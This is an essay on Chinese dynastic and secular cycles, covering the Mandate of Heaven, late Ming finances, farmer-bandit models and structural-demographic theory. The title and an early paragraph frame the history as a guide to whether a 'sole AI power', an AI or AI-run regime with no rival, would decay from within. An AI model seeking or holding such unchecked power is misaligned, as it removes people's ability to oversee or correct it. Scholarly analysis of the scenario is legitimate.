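# Dynastic and Secular Cycles in Unified Empires, and Whether a Sole AI Power Would Follow Them

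## Unity and division in imperial history

Imperial China was a series of hereditary monarchies that lasted, with long interruptions, from 221 BC to 1912. One ruling house sometimes governed the whole country, but at other times several states divided it and fought over it. A unified empire is a state that rules nearly all of the region its rivals could hold and has no equal there. The Han, Tang, Ming and Qing empires all reached that position and later lost it. Their history bears on whether a power that has beaten every rival can still fall from within, and whether another then takes its place.

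The traditional Chinese explanation for why regimes fall is the dynastic cycle, in which a ruling house rises, declines, loses the Mandate of Heaven (its divine licence to rule) and is replaced by a successor. Modern theorists have instead looked for causes in population, rivalry within the elite and state finances. The question of why regimes fall also applies to a sole AI power, meaning one AI system, a group of AI systems acting as one, or a human regime run by AI, with no rival able to resist it. Like a unified empire, such a power would have no equal left to defeat it, so the threats to it would be largely internal. China has a long and well-dated record of how states in that position have ended.

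### From the Qin to the Qing

Before 221 BC, China was divided among warring states. Chen and Ma (2023), in *States and Wars*, count thirty at the start of that era. Qin conquered its last six rivals, and its king took the title of First Emperor. He governed through appointed officials instead of hereditary lords, and later empires kept that system long after his dynasty fell.

| Years | Rulers | Condition | How the period ended |
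|---|---|---|---|
| 221–207 BC | Qin | United | Rebels sacked the capital |
| 202 BC–AD 220 | Han (interrupted AD 9–23) | United | Revolt, then rule by warlords |
| 220–589 | Three Kingdoms, Jin, northern and southern dynasties | Divided, except for a few decades after 280 | The Sui, a northern house, conquered the south |
| 589–618 | Sui | United | Failed wars in Korea, then widespread revolt |
| 618–907 | Tang | United, but loosely after 763 | Revolt, then a general's seizure of the throne |
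| 907–1279 | Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms; then Song alongside northern rivals | Divided | Mongol conquest |
| 1279–1368 | Yuan (Mongol) | United | Chinese rebels founded the Ming |
| 1368–1644 | Ming | United | Rebels took Beijing; the Manchus drove them out |
| 1644–1912 | Qing (Manchu) | United | Revolution |

Most of these dates are for ruling houses, which can outlast their power, so any measure of how regularly empires fall depends on what counts as the fall. The Han court lost control to warlords after a great revolt in 184, a generation before the last Han emperor abdicated. The Tang never fully recovered from the rebellion of the general An Lushan (755–763), after which provincial military governors acted largely independently, yet the family reigned for another 144 years. Historians also disagree about when a house ended. *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate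 causes* (Gao, Ludlow and colleagues, 2021) compares 56 authorities on the fall of 68 dynasties and finds at least one rival date for 44 of them.

By the definition above, the Song was one of several powers and not a unified empire. It brought most of the Chinese heartland under one ruler by 979, and many lists count it among the unifying dynasties. But it could not defeat the Liao state to its north, and under a treaty of 1004 it paid the Liao a yearly tribute.

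The Song fell to conquest from outside, but no unified empire in the table fell that way alone. Rebels brought down the Qin, the Sui and the Yuan. The Han and the Tang broke up under their own generals and governors. Chinese rebels had already taken the Ming capital when the Manchus arrived. This pattern is partly true by definition, since a state without an equal in its region has no neighbor that could simply conquer it, but supremacy over every rival still did not save any of these dynasties.

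### Unrest, new houses and reunification

The second half of the question is harder, partly because describing empires as "rising and falling" conflates three events that can each happen without the others. The first is unrest, which may grow into breakdown, the loss of central control through civil war, revolt or secession. The second is a change of ruling house. The third is reunification, the return of one ruler over the region after a period of division.

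The Taiping war of 1851–1864 was an enormous revolt that did not produce a new dynasty. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations four times. His followers marched north from the southern province of Guangxi and made Nanjing their capital after taking it in 1853. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, put the dead at over 20 million. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decadal East Asian monsoon anomalies and implications for societal conflicts*, cite an estimate of 100 million, which would be nearly a quarter of their 1851 population figure of about 430 million. With losses on either scale, the court in Beijing should have fallen, and its own forces could not stop the rebels. A Chinese official, Zeng Guofan, raised an army in his home province of Hunan and retook Nanjing in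 1864. By then his troops were a match for any the dynasty had, but he disbanded them within months, and the Qing reigned for another 48 years. Chen and Ma credit his belief in the legitimacy of a single emperor, even a Manchu one. That may be right, but it also means that the dynasty's survival depended for a time on one general's decision.

The change from Ming to Qing ended a dynasty but interrupted China's unity only briefly. The rebel Li Zicheng took Beijing in 1644, and the Ming emperor killed himself. In the same year the Manchus, a people from beyond the Great Wall, defeated Li and occupied the city. Remnants of the Ming court held out in the south until 1662, which is why some historians prefer that year for the end of the dynasty. No one ruled the whole country during those roughly eighteen years, which were violent. But the Manchus took over the Ming claim to the Mandate of Heaven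 and kept much of the Ming system of government.

After the Han, by contrast, ruling houses changed repeatedly and nobody restored unity for long. The Jin dynasty reunited the country in 280, but its princes fought a civil war, and by 317 it had lost the north. Chen and Ma count ten nomadic and thirty-five agrarian regimes between 220 and 581. A list of the dynasties that rose and fell in those centuries would be long but would contain almost no information about reunification. The same caution applies to the 68 "collapses" that Gao and colleagues study, because their list includes many regional kingdoms. Over the same two thousand years, the table lists only six unified empires that ended, or seven counting the brief union under the Jin.

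### Causes, pressures and triggers

Explanations of these events differ first in whether they place the cause outside or inside the society. Orlandi and colleagues classify competition from foreign states and environmental shocks, such as drought, as external causes. They classify hunger for land, frustration among educated men who cannot get office, and government spending that exceeds revenue as internal causes.

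Internal and external causes are hard to separate in practice. The Manchus were an external enemy in 1643 and the government by 1645, and Chen and Ma count 33 regimes of nomadic origin that moved south of the Great Wall to rule over farmers. Foreign wars also do internal damage by emptying the treasury and discrediting the court. Whether a drought becomes a famine depends on how much grain the state has stored. The Qing ran public granaries for this purpose, and for most of the eighteenth century natural disasters caused little unrest. In 1792, however, the Qianlong emperor ordered relief in the province of Zhili and discovered that officials had grossly overstated the grain reserves. This shortfall was an internal failure that left the province more vulnerable to an external shock such as a bad harvest.

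The fall of the Tang also had several interacting causes. Kempf, Depaermentier and colleagues (2025), in *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty*, accept the historians' account of revolts and coups and ask why the rebels succeeded. Their answer includes raids from the north, floods, and droughts that grew worse after 800. The droughts did more damage because farmers had been switching from millet, which tolerates dry years, to wheat and rice, which do not. The frontier garrisons then depended on grain from far away. The evidence for this is indirect, because the model uses climate data from 1980 to 2018 to map where crops would be at risk. It identifies weak points in the food supply but does not measure ninth-century harvests.

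A separate distinction concerns timing. Structural pressures build slowly, over years or decades, and an observer can follow them as they grow. Triggers are sudden and much harder to predict, and they release pressure that has already built up. A pressure may be internal or external, and so may a trigger: population growth is a slow internal pressure, a cooling climate a slow external one, and a disputed succession a sudden internal trigger. (Some authors speak of "ultimate" and "proximate" causes instead, but the words are treacherous. Gao and colleagues call a small shock that finishes off a strained dynasty the ultimate cause of its fall, while for Kempf and colleagues an ultimate cause is one that stands further back, behind the immediate events.)

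If pressures and triggers work together, the more pressure a state is under, the smaller the trigger it should take to bring it down. Gao and colleagues tested this with volcanic eruptions, which cool the climate and can weaken the summer rains, and which no dynasty could have caused. Sulphate in polar ice dates 156 eruptions between AD 1 and 1915. For 62 of the 68 collapses, at least one eruption occurred between ten years before the collapse and two years after it. Randomly timed eruptions would do so for about 44. When the researchers shuffled the collapse dates 10,000 times, the random dates almost never had as many eruptions near them as the real ones (p = 0.0005).

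They then used warfare to measure existing stress before the 25 collapses after 850, for which yearly counts of warfare exist. Collapses that followed larger eruptions tended to have less warfare before them, with a rank correlation of −0.41. In ordinary years the correlation was close to zero. The Yuan fell in 1368 after the heaviest fighting in the set, with no eruption beforehand. The Later Jin, a short-lived northern dynasty, fell in 946 after large eruptions and comparatively little war. The Ming fell after both large eruptions and heavy fighting.

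This is decent evidence for the general idea, with two reservations. First, several of the collapses came within a few years of one another and so share the same eruptions, which leaves fewer independent cases than 68 or 25. Second, no Chinese dynasty fell soon after Samalas in 1257, Huaynaputina in 1600 or Tambora in 1815, which were among the most powerful eruptions of the past two thousand years. That fits poorly with the idea that a large enough shock can bring down a state without much prior stress.

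Researchers disagree about what triggered the Taiping war, and their disagreement shows how hard such claims are to test. Zhao and colleagues reconstructed monsoon history from the yearly layers of a stalagmite in southwestern China and found exceptionally strong monsoons in 1848–1851, when floods in the river basins drove peasants off their land. Many moved to Guangxi, where the revolt began. Farmland per head there dropped below 800 square metres, against a national average of about 1,190, and drought was spreading. On this account, the weather triggered a revolt in a society already under pressure from population growth. But Orlandi and colleagues, using 28 decades of Qing data, found that neither drought nor famine predicted internal war in the same decade or the next.

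Both findings could be true. If drought causes revolt only when pressure is already high, a regression that assigns it the same effect in every decade will tend to miss its role. But the stalagmite study starts from a well-known rebellion and looks for bad weather around the same time, which is weaker evidence than a pattern across many decades.

### Cycle, trend or accident

None of this yet shows that Chinese history moved in cycles, because a true cycle requires more than similar events recurring. Each phase has to bring about the next, and the end of one round has to restore the conditions for another. *Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties* (2021) reviews a family of mathematical models with this property. They divide the population into farmers, bandits and rulers. When there are too many people for the food supply, some farmers turn to banditry, tax revenue falls, and the state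 can no longer pay its army and officials. The dynasty collapses and the population shrinks. With fewer people to feed, a new dynasty can establish itself, and the process starts over. Whether real dynasties behaved this way is a separate question, and one early model of this kind had fourteen equations but no comparison with data.

A trend, unlike a cycle, moves in one direction. The fourteenth-century novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* opens with a famous statement of the cyclical view: "Those long divided shall be united; those long united shall be divided." Chen and Ma point out the irony that long division had already ended by the time of the novel. They describe a drift towards unity from the tenth century onwards, with fewer and larger competitors and shorter periods of disintegration. On their own dates, however, the division after the Tang lasted 364 years, about as long as the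 361 years after the Han. The form of division changed more clearly, from as many as seventeen regimes side by side in the early tenth century to a few large rivals facing the Song later. After the Mongol conquest, no division of comparable length occurred under the emperors, whereas a pure cycle would have kept producing long divisions.

The remaining possibility is that dynasties fell by accident. Suppose every ruling house faced the same 1-in-200 chance of falling each year, whatever its age. Houses would last 200 years on average, but a house in its 150th year could expect to last as much longer as a new one. A historian could easily mistake the result for a cycle. For example, the peaks of rebellion that Chen and Ma single out came in the 620s, 1260s, 1550s and 1850s. The intervals between them were about 640, 290 and 300 years, so only the last two suggest a regular period. The peaks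 also did not reliably end a dynasty, since the Ming lasted some 90 years after the 1550s.

The answer may differ for unrest, changes of dynasty and reunification. Orlandi and colleagues, who favour a theory of recurring crisis, hold that states approach breakdown in much the same way, but that the crisis can end in many ways: reform, revolution, population decline or conquest from outside. If they are right, evidence that empires decay in a regular pattern is of little help in predicting whether they will be reunified.

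## The Chinese dynastic cycle

The traditional Chinese account treats the fall of one dynasty and the rise of the next as a single event, in which the Mandate of Heaven passes from the old to the new. In this view, a time without a rightful ruler can only be an interval between dynasties. Modern historians don't appeal to Heaven, but many accept the same sequence and explain it through land and taxes.

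### The Mandate of Heaven

Around 1046 BC the Zhou, a people on the western edge of the Shang kingdom, overthrew the Shang kings and had to justify it. They argued that Heaven had given the Shang a mandate to rule and had taken it back when the Shang kings became corrupt. They cited as precedent an earlier dynasty, the Xia, which they said had lost the same mandate to the Shang. No bronze inscription from the first centuries of Zhou rule mentions the Xia, and archaeologists have not yet proved that it existed.

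The argument could also work against the Zhou, since Heaven might abandon them too. It based the right to rule on performance rather than noble birth, and the founders of both the Han and the Ming were commoners. The philosopher Mencius, in the fourth century BC, ranked the people above the ruler and saw no difference between overthrowing a wicked king and punishing a common criminal. Xunzi, a more conservative thinker, accepted rebellion only when a ruler's failures had made it inevitable. Han Feizi rejected rebellion altogether. No dynasty wrote a right of rebellion into its laws, and rebels remained criminals until they won.

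That saying also shows why the Mandate is a weak explanation. If the proof that a house has lost the Mandate is its overthrow, no event can count against the doctrine, and nobody can use it to predict a fall. Claimants could also fabricate signs in nature, so these were not a reliable independent check. Wang Mang, who interrupted the Han in AD 9, fabricated omens that Heaven had chosen him. In 220 a court diviner listed many portents in favor of Cao Pi, the minister to whom the last Han emperor then abdicated.

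The traditional histories also give a moral account of decline, which is easier to test. In this account, founders are vigorous and frugal, but their heirs grow up in the palace and lose touch with the country. Favorites take over, officials turn corrupt, and the people rebel. The last Ming emperor, Chongzhen, fits this badly. He removed the most powerful eunuch of the previous reign within months of taking the throne in 1627, and he worked hard at governing, though he dismissed and executed ministers at a ruinous rate. A defender of the account could blame his grandfather, the Wanli emperor, who for decades refused to hold court or fill vacant offices. But if the fault can lie two or three reigns back, the account will fit almost any dynasty.

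The doctrine influenced events even though it explains little. Emperors took floods and famines as reasons to examine their own conduct, and revolts often followed disasters because people read the disasters as signs that Heaven had turned away. A bad harvest was therefore more dangerous to a Chinese emperor than to a king whose title rested on descent alone.

### From virtue to tax registers

The administrative account starts with a new dynasty taking power after years of war. Many people have died or fled, land lies empty, and the old landowning families have lost much of their property. The government registers households and surveys fields. Because land is plentiful and the records are up to date, it can tax lightly and still collect enough.

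The records then go out of date. Officials and holders of examination degrees have exemptions, and great families use influence or bribes to keep their fields off the registers, but the county still owes the same total. Suppose that 1,000 equal households owe a total of 1,000 ounces of silver, or one ounce each. If 300 of them sell their land to exempt owners, each of the remaining 700 owes about 1.43 ounces. Each remaining household then has more reason to sell, or to sign its land over to a powerful neighbor and farm it as a tenant. When only 400 taxpayers remain, each owes 2.5 ounces. This can happen without unusual corruption, and the officials who could stop it often belong to the families that gain from it.

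Eventually the remaining peasants cannot pay their taxes, and revenue falls short. The government cuts spending where neglect does not show at once, by running down the granaries, putting off dyke repairs and leaving frontier garrisons unpaid. When a harvest fails, hungry peasants and unpaid soldiers join the same revolt. The court must then either tax the districts it still controls more heavily, which pushes them towards revolt too, or let provincial commanders raise their own armies. The fighting depopulates the land, and the winner registers it again for taxation.

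The bad harvest explains less than any of the other steps. *Climate and China's Dynastic Cycles* cites a count of 4,180 famines serious enough to enter the histories, spread over 826 of the 2,117 years of dynastic rule, or 39%. If famine years came at random, only about one decade in 140 would have had none. Almost any dynasty will therefore have suffered a famine shortly before it fell, but it will also have survived dozens of others. In this account, the last one was fatal because the granaries were empty and the soldiers unpaid.

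### The late Ming treasury

The Ming left enough figures to trace the process. Its founder ordered household registers in 1381, which local officials were to revise every ten years. The *History of Ming*, completed under the Qing in 1739, gives about 850 million mu (a mu is roughly a fifteenth of a hectare) of registered land in 1393 but only about 423 million in 1502. The official Huo Tao complained in 1529 that the missing land had either gone to princes' estates or been hidden by cunning owners. Some historians distrust the 1393 figure, which may include land that nobody farmed, so the true loss was probably smaller.

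The emperor's relatives were a large part of the problem. Every male descendant of the founder could claim a stipend, and the clan kept growing. In 1562 the censor Lin Run reported that the provinces sent 4 million shi of grain (a shi is about 100 liters) to the capital each year but owed 8.53 million to the imperial clan. Shanxi province kept 1.52 million shi for its own needs and owed its resident princes 3.12 million. The state could not pay this much, and many lesser clansmen lived in poverty.

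A declining dynasty could recover for a time. Zhang Juzheng, the chief minister from 1572, cut spending, built up a reserve of silver and ordered a new land survey. The survey raised the registered area to about 701 million mu, although some magistrates shortened the measuring rod to report more land. After Zhang died in 1582, the Wanli emperor stripped him of his honors and confiscated his family's property. Three wars between 1592 and 1600, the largest of them in Korea, then cost at least 11 million taels of silver (a tael is about 37 grams). In the 1570s, the main silver treasury in Beijing had received only about 4 million taels a year, because most taxes still came in as grain.

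War with the Manchus began in 1618. The court paid for it, and later for fighting rebels at home, with surcharges on land:

| Date | Purpose | Added yearly demand (million taels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1618–1620 | War against the Manchus | 5.2 |
| Early 1630s | The same war | 1.4 |
| 1637 | Suppressing rebels | 2.8 |
| 1639 | Training more troops | 7.3 |
| | Total | 16.7 |

To save money, the court also cut the government courier service in 1629, and by the usual account Li Zicheng was one of the men who lost their posts. His home province, Shaanxi, was suffering from drought and full of unpaid soldiers. He joined the rebels and in 1644 took Beijing, whose garrison had not been paid for months.

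Nearly every step of the administrative account appears in this record, but the average tax burden seems too small to fit it. Spread over 600 million mu, all the surcharges come to less than 0.03 taels per mu, perhaps a few percent of an ordinary harvest. The historian Ray Huang argued that Ming taxes were too low, and that the dynasty suffered from a rigid system that could not raise money where the wealth was. The two views are compatible if the burden was very uneven. The court charged roughly the same rate per mu on the dry fields of Shaanxi as on the rich rice land of the south, and influential owners could avoid paying. In that case, the late Ming failed because it taxed the wrong people, and the danger would not show up in an average tax rate.

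The Qing fits the last step only loosely. It cancelled the surcharges in 1644 but largely went back to the Ming figures from the Wanli reign for its basic tax quotas. It did more to remove recent demands and privileges than to resurvey the land.

Chinese politicians still discuss how a government could interrupt this process. In 1945 the politician Huang Yanpei asked Mao Zedong how the Communist Party would escape the dynastic cycle. Mao answered that democracy was the way out, because public oversight would keep the government from slackening. In 2021 the party adopted a "second answer", self-revolution, by which it means rooting out its own corruption. Zhang Juzheng's reforms also imposed discipline from within the government, and much of what he achieved did not survive him.

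### Farmers, bandits and rulers

The economist Dan Usher asked whether a dynastic cycle could be explained without appealing to virtue. *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (Usher 1989) models a society of farmers, bandits and rulers, and assumes that the rulers tax farmers and hunt bandits only for their own benefit. Society can then alternate between despotism, in which all three groups exist in substantial numbers, and anarchy, in which there are hardly any rulers. An earlier version of the paper (Usher 1986) made the risk of death in combat a major influence on population growth, so a violent period can relieve the crowding that helped cause it.

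Whether the cycle occurs depends on which of two limits the population reaches first. As the population grows on a fixed area of land, farmers become poorer and the surplus left for each ruler shrinks. At one limit, poverty stops further growth. At the other, the surplus is so small that rulers do better as bandits. If poverty stops growth first, ruling remains more profitable than banditry, and despotism settles into a permanent, poor, stationary state. If the surplus becomes too small first, the rulers desert and the state collapses into anarchy. Equally greedy rulers can therefore maintain a lasting regime in one country and cause repeated collapse in another. In this model the state collapses because the ruling class deserts it, which resembles the end of the Han and the Tang, when generals and governors seized what they could.

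Usher's model shows that a cycle is possible, but not that China had one. Usher did not test the model against data or even give numerical values for its parameters. Still, *Secular Cycles and Millennial Trends* (Korotayev, Zinkina and Andreev, 2016) places it at the start of the mathematical modeling of population cycles in agrarian states.

Any model of the dynastic cycle needs a mechanism by which crowding leads to collapse, and the standard logistic equation has none. In that equation, d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*C*), growth slows to zero as the population *N* approaches *C*, the number the land can support, and the population then stays at that level. Sergey Nefedov objects in *A Model of Demographic Cycles in a Traditional Society* (2004) that this leaves out overshoot, in which the population passes the limit, deaths rise sharply and numbers crash.

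In *Famine, Revolt, and the Dynastic Cycle*, Chu and Lee (1994) argued that ordinary models, in which crowding affects births and deaths at each age, cannot explain why population declines in China so often coincided with civil war and a change of dynasty. In their model, people switch between farming and banditry depending on which offers better prospects. Famine or crowding therefore drives more people into banditry until war has reduced the population and farming becomes the better choice again.

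Usher did not test his model, but *Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties* compares several versions of its own model with historical data on population growth. The versions differ in how they model population change. The paper reports that one version fitted notably well and that the findings on the whole supported the proposed chain of causes. This support is indirect because the test concerns population size, not the number of bandits.

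The population figures raise a further difficulty because, as Korotayev and colleagues note, the Chinese censuses counted taxpayers for most of the period from AD 2 to 1851. The registered population fell from about 56 million in 157, under the Later Han, to about 16 million in 280. Many people had died, but the state had also lost the ability to count many who were still alive. If the administrative account is right, recorded population will shrink when government fails even if nobody dies, which would make a model of famine and war look more accurate than it is. *Demographic Impacts of Climatic Fluctuations in Northeast China 1749 1909* (2024) adds that Chu and Lee, like most others in the field, assumed that declines came from extra deaths, although families in hard times may also have had fewer children. The bandit wars did not cause any decline that came from fewer births.

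Later modelers worked out the choice between farming and banditry in more detail. *Dynastic cycle* (Saeed and Pavlov, 2006) starts a simulation with 100 farmers, 10 bandits and 10 soldiers. The farmers produce 120 units of food, of which the soldiers take 15 in tax and the bandits steal 5, so each farmer keeps one unit. Each bandit also ends up with one unit, half from theft and half from forbidden trades such as gambling, so nobody gains by switching. Adding five farmers, or 5%, raises food production by only about 1.5% because land is fixed. Some farmers turn to banditry, the state hires soldiers to stop them, and taxes rise to pay the soldiers. After a swing, the society settles at a poorer, more heavily policed equilibrium rather than collapsing, much like Usher's stationary state.

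A more general form comes from Gross and Feudel (2018), in *Generalized models as a universal approach to the analysis of nonlinear dynamical systems*. With *X* for farmers, *Y* for bandits and *Z* for rulers, their equations are:

d*X*/d*t* = *S*(*X*) − *C*(*X*, *Y*) − *T*(*X*, *Z*)

d*Y*/d*t* = *ηC*(*X*, *Y*) − *L*(*Y*, *Z*) − *M*(*Y*)

d*Z*/d*t* = *νC*(*X*, *Y*) − *R*(*Z*)

Here *S* is the farmers' natural growth, *C* their losses to crime and *T* their losses to taxes. Crime increases the number of bandits at a rate *η*. It also increases the number of rulers, at a rate *ν*, because frightened farmers are more willing to support them. *L* stands for the bandits the rulers eliminate, and *M* and *R* for death and retirement. The model is structured like a food chain, and a cycle can arise because each group's numbers lag behind those of the group it lives on.

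In these equations, land shortage tends to stabilize the number of farmers, whereas in Usher's model it can bring down the state. When land is full, extra farmers add nothing to *S* but still lose something to crime and taxes, so their numbers tend to fall back to where they were. When land is plentiful, growth in their numbers can lead to further growth. Although the models share a name and the same three groups of people, evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

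*Historical dynamics of the Chinese dynasties* objects to all explanations in which peasants overthrow the dynasty, because peasants lack the weapons, training and organization to bring down a state. On this view, members of the elite fight one another, the state weakens, and popular revolts then succeed, often under elite leaders. The fall of the Sui fits well, since the founder of the Tang was a Sui general and a relative of the emperor. Li Zicheng fits less well, because he was not an aristocrat and did take the Ming capital. But he had many former soldiers in his army, and the Ming's best troops were on the Manchu frontier.

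### Qin, Sui and Song

The Qin lasted about fifteen years as a unified empire. The doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven easily explains its fall, since the First Emperor was a tyrant and Heaven withdrew its support. The administrative account explains it less well, because fifteen years is too short for registers to decay or for great families to accumulate exemptions. The Qin state seems to have failed because its controls were too effective. It could find and conscript huge numbers of men for walls, roads and the emperor's tomb, including in territories it had only just conquered. After the First Emperor died in 210 BC, the rebels included peasants, convicts, minor officials and nobles of the defeated kingdoms, who wanted their states back.

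The Sui fell 29 years after it reunited the country, and its finances contradict the account more directly. By 609 it had registered nearly 9 million households, far more than the early Tang could find. Its granaries were full. The second Tang emperor later said that the Sui had stored enough to last fifty or sixty years, and in 617 rebels captured one of the largest granaries and won followers by handing out the grain. The second Sui emperor ruined the dynasty by the way he used its resources, above all in three failed invasions of Korea between 612 and 614. People exhausted by the preparations revolted before the first army marched.

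Two of the seven unified dynasties ended long before slow decay could have ruined them, and the Yuan, which lasted 89 years, is a doubtful case. One could call these failed foundings and apply the cycle only to dynasties that survive their first two or three generations. This is reasonable because a regime that has just won a war faces dangers that an established one does not. But the cycle would then no longer describe every dynasty, and the only clear cases would be the Han, Tang, Ming and Qing.

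The Song raises a different problem, because no great revolt brought it down. It lasted 319 years, losing the north to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, in 1127 and falling to the Mongols in 1279. Its last three emperors were small children, so the moral account has no wicked final ruler, and the histories put much of the blame on the chief minister Jia Sidao instead. The Song did show some of the administrative symptoms. In 1263 Jia tried to feed the army by forcing large landowners to sell part of their estates to the state, which made him many enemies among them. But the Song faced an enemy that had already conquered much of Asia, and it held out for more than four decades. Because the Song was never a unified empire, its end is little evidence of how states without rivals fall, but it does count against a doctrine meant to cover every dynasty.

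### The official histories

Much of the evidence for the dynastic cycle comes from official historians who had a reason to find one. From the Tang onwards, the government compiled the histories of earlier dynasties, and the compilers served a dynasty that had gained the throne through another's fall. They modelled their work on the *Book of Han* and explained each state's rise and fall by the conduct of its first and last rulers. The ruling dynasty needed a virtuous founder and a depraved last emperor in these histories to support its own claim to the Mandate of Heaven.

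The Song and the Qing both described earlier dynasties in ways that supported their own claim to rule. Between 907 and 960, five short-lived dynasties held the north. None of them ruled all of China, and the founder of the first was embarrassingly brutal. The Song official Xue Juzheng nevertheless wrote a history in which the Mandate passed through all five, because the Song needed an unbroken line from the Tang to itself. The Qing maintained that rebels had destroyed the Ming and that the Manchus had merely restored order, although the Manchus had been at war with the Ming since 1618.

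Excavated documents sometimes let historians check what a dynasty wrote about its predecessor. The Han historian Sima Qian writes that the first revolt against the Qin began in 209 BC, when rain delayed a party of conscripts who knew that the penalty for lateness was death. In 1975 archaeologists opened the tomb of a Qin official at Shuihudi and found copies of Qin laws written on bamboo. The laws punish lateness for labor service with a reprimand or a fine, and they excuse delays due to rain. The conscripts in the story were on their way to garrison duty, for which the rules may have been harsher, so the laws do not disprove the story, but they make the Qin look less like the lawless tyranny of the Han accounts.

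The usual reply is that bias affects the portraits of emperors more than the dates and totals. A new government had practical reasons to preserve its predecessor's tax records accurately, as the Qing did when it based its quotas on Ming figures. This defends the numbers better than the story around them. Huo Tao and Lin Run were Ming officials arguing for reform, so they had strong reasons to make conditions look bad, and the Qing compilers had strong reasons to include their complaints. Similar complaints about great estates and lost taxpayers appear in the records of dynasties that lasted another century or more. The administrative account is therefore better supported than the moral one, but it also reflects some of the same hindsight.

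### Fairbank's objection

The American historian John K. Fairbank made a more basic objection in 1960, when he called the dynastic cycle "a major block to the understanding of the fundamental dynamics of Chinese history". If every dynasty repeats the last, then nothing important happens between the Han and the Qing, and historians have no reason to look for changes in technology, the economy or society. Fairbank accepted the cycle only as a fairly superficial political pattern on top of those changes. The historian Morris Rossabi adds that the cycle exaggerates the importance of emperors and makes periods without a strong dynasty look insignificant. It particularly undervalues the Song period, when China was divided but its economy developed rapidly.

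Fairbank's objection is a fair criticism of the traditional doctrine. It has less force against the administrative account, which requires only that states repeatedly had trouble keeping wealthy people on the tax rolls. That problem could recur under very different conditions. Han peasants paid in grain, coin and labor. By the late Ming, many taxes were due in silver, much of which came from Japan and the Americas, so the treasury depended on foreign trade in a way the Han treasury had not.

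Korotayev and colleagues go further and argue that the cycles helped to cause long-term change. On their account, farmers have the most reason to raise yields in the middle of a cycle, when land is becoming scarce but the state has not yet broken down. The improvements only postpone the collapse, but they survive it, as do canals and roads, so the next empire can support more people and grow larger. Korotayev and colleagues tested some predictions of the underlying theory on nine cycles, six from China and the rest from Babylon, Rome and Mughal India. States tended to expand when population was growing fast and people were relatively well fed, and to stop expanding or shrink when their core regions were most crowded. These tests covered territory and living standards. They did not cover the claim that scarcity drove innovation, which rests on argument and is the part that would answer Fairbank.

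## Secular cycles and elite overproduction

In the dynastic cycle, wealthy families weaken the state mainly by avoiding its taxes. Structural-demographic theory holds that they also weaken it by becoming too numerous. On this theory, unrest comes from the combined effect of three pressures: immiseration, a lasting fall in ordinary people's living standards; competition within the elite for too few positions; and fiscal distress, in which the state spends more than it receives and uses up its reserves. In a secular (century-scale) cycle, these pressures build up and subside along with population over two or three centuries.

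### From revolutions to cycles

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone wanted to explain why revolts and civil wars broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the middle of the seventeenth century, and why another series followed in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth. A foolish king or a costly war could explain one of them, but not why so many happened at about the same time. In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls finding an answer by accident after he took the only teaching job left in 1978, in a course on American family demography. He learned from the course that the postwar baby boom had affected housing, jobs, universities and government spending all at once. He reasoned that a larger and longer rise in population would do far more damage in a farming society.

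He then went through the available population histories and found that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900, including the fall of the Ming and the Taiping war. In two quieter periods, roughly 1450–1550 and 1660–1760, he found almost no growth. His finding for the second period fits Europe better than China, where by most estimates the population was already growing fast in the early eighteenth century.

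Goldstone's teachers rejected his first proposal to study the subject. One of them, Theda Skocpol, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel when there are too many of them. *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*, which he published in 1991, largely avoids this objection because population growth acts through institutions in his theory. As population grows, prices rise, armies grow, and the government needs more money than its taxes bring in. Rents go up and wages go down. Some families grow rich from these changes and seek offices and honors, but a government short of money cannot create enough for all of them. Landless people move to the cities, where crowds are easier to organize and harder to control.

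Goldstone attributed the pauses in population growth to disease and bad weather, so his theory explained revolutions but not why they recur. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had studied booms and crashes among beetles, mice and deer, addressed this gap in *Historical Dynamics* (2003), a study of why states grow into empires and why empires collapse. In his version, unrest in turn reduces population. Civil war kills people, spreads disease and discourages marriage, and farmers abandon fields too far from a fortress to be safe. Population falls, the pressure eventually eases, and growth can begin again.

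*Secular Cycles* (Turchin and Nefedov, 2009) compares this theory with eight historical cycles, two each from England, France, Rome and Russia. None of the eight is Chinese. The shortest, in Muscovy, lasted 160 years (1460–1620), and the longest, in medieval England, lasted 335 (1150–1485). The theory therefore predicts the order of events much more firmly than their dates.

### The four phases

| | Expansion | Stagflation | Crisis | Depression |
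|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Grows faster and faster | High; growth slows | Falls from its peak | Low; no lasting growth |
| Real wages | High | Fall to their lowest point | Rise unevenly | High but variable |
| Rents | Low | High | Fall, with fluctuations | Low but variable |
| Elites | Few; modest spending | Multiply and spend freely | Numerous and divided | Shrink through war and loss of rank |
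| State finances | Surpluses | Costs outgrow revenue | Bankruptcy | Weak, with brief recoveries |
| Unrest | Falls to a low point | Low but rising | Reaches its peak | Repeated civil war, then decline |

Expansion ends when farmers have taken up the good land. More people then compete for the same fields and jobs, so rents rise and wages fall in the next phase, called stagflation (an economist's word for stagnation combined with rising prices). Peasants have little grain in store during this phase, though it can look like a golden age to a visitor because cities grow and the rich build and collect. A run of bad harvests or an epidemic can now kill many people. The state then loses taxpayers when it is already spending too much, and the crisis begins.

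The depression phase is where the theory differs most from that of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Turchin and Nefedov expect the fighting to go on after the population has fallen, until the elite has shrunk as well, because the remaining peasants cannot support so many lords. If food were the only problem, a society that had lost a third of its people should recover quickly, since the survivors would have plenty of land.

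The length of each phase varies widely. Turchin and Nefedov date the crisis of the late Roman Republic to the century from 130 to 30 BC, and that of seventeenth-century England to the twenty years after 1640. They give neither of the Russian cycles a separate depression phase.

### More aspirants than positions

Sociologists use "elite" for people who have power over others, whether through force, wealth, office or influence over opinion. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, an outline on Turchin's website, separates established elites, who inherited their position, from new elites, who worked their way up. Aspirants want an elite position but either do not have one or are about to lose it, like many younger sons of noble families. Counter-elites are aspirants who have failed and turned against the existing order.

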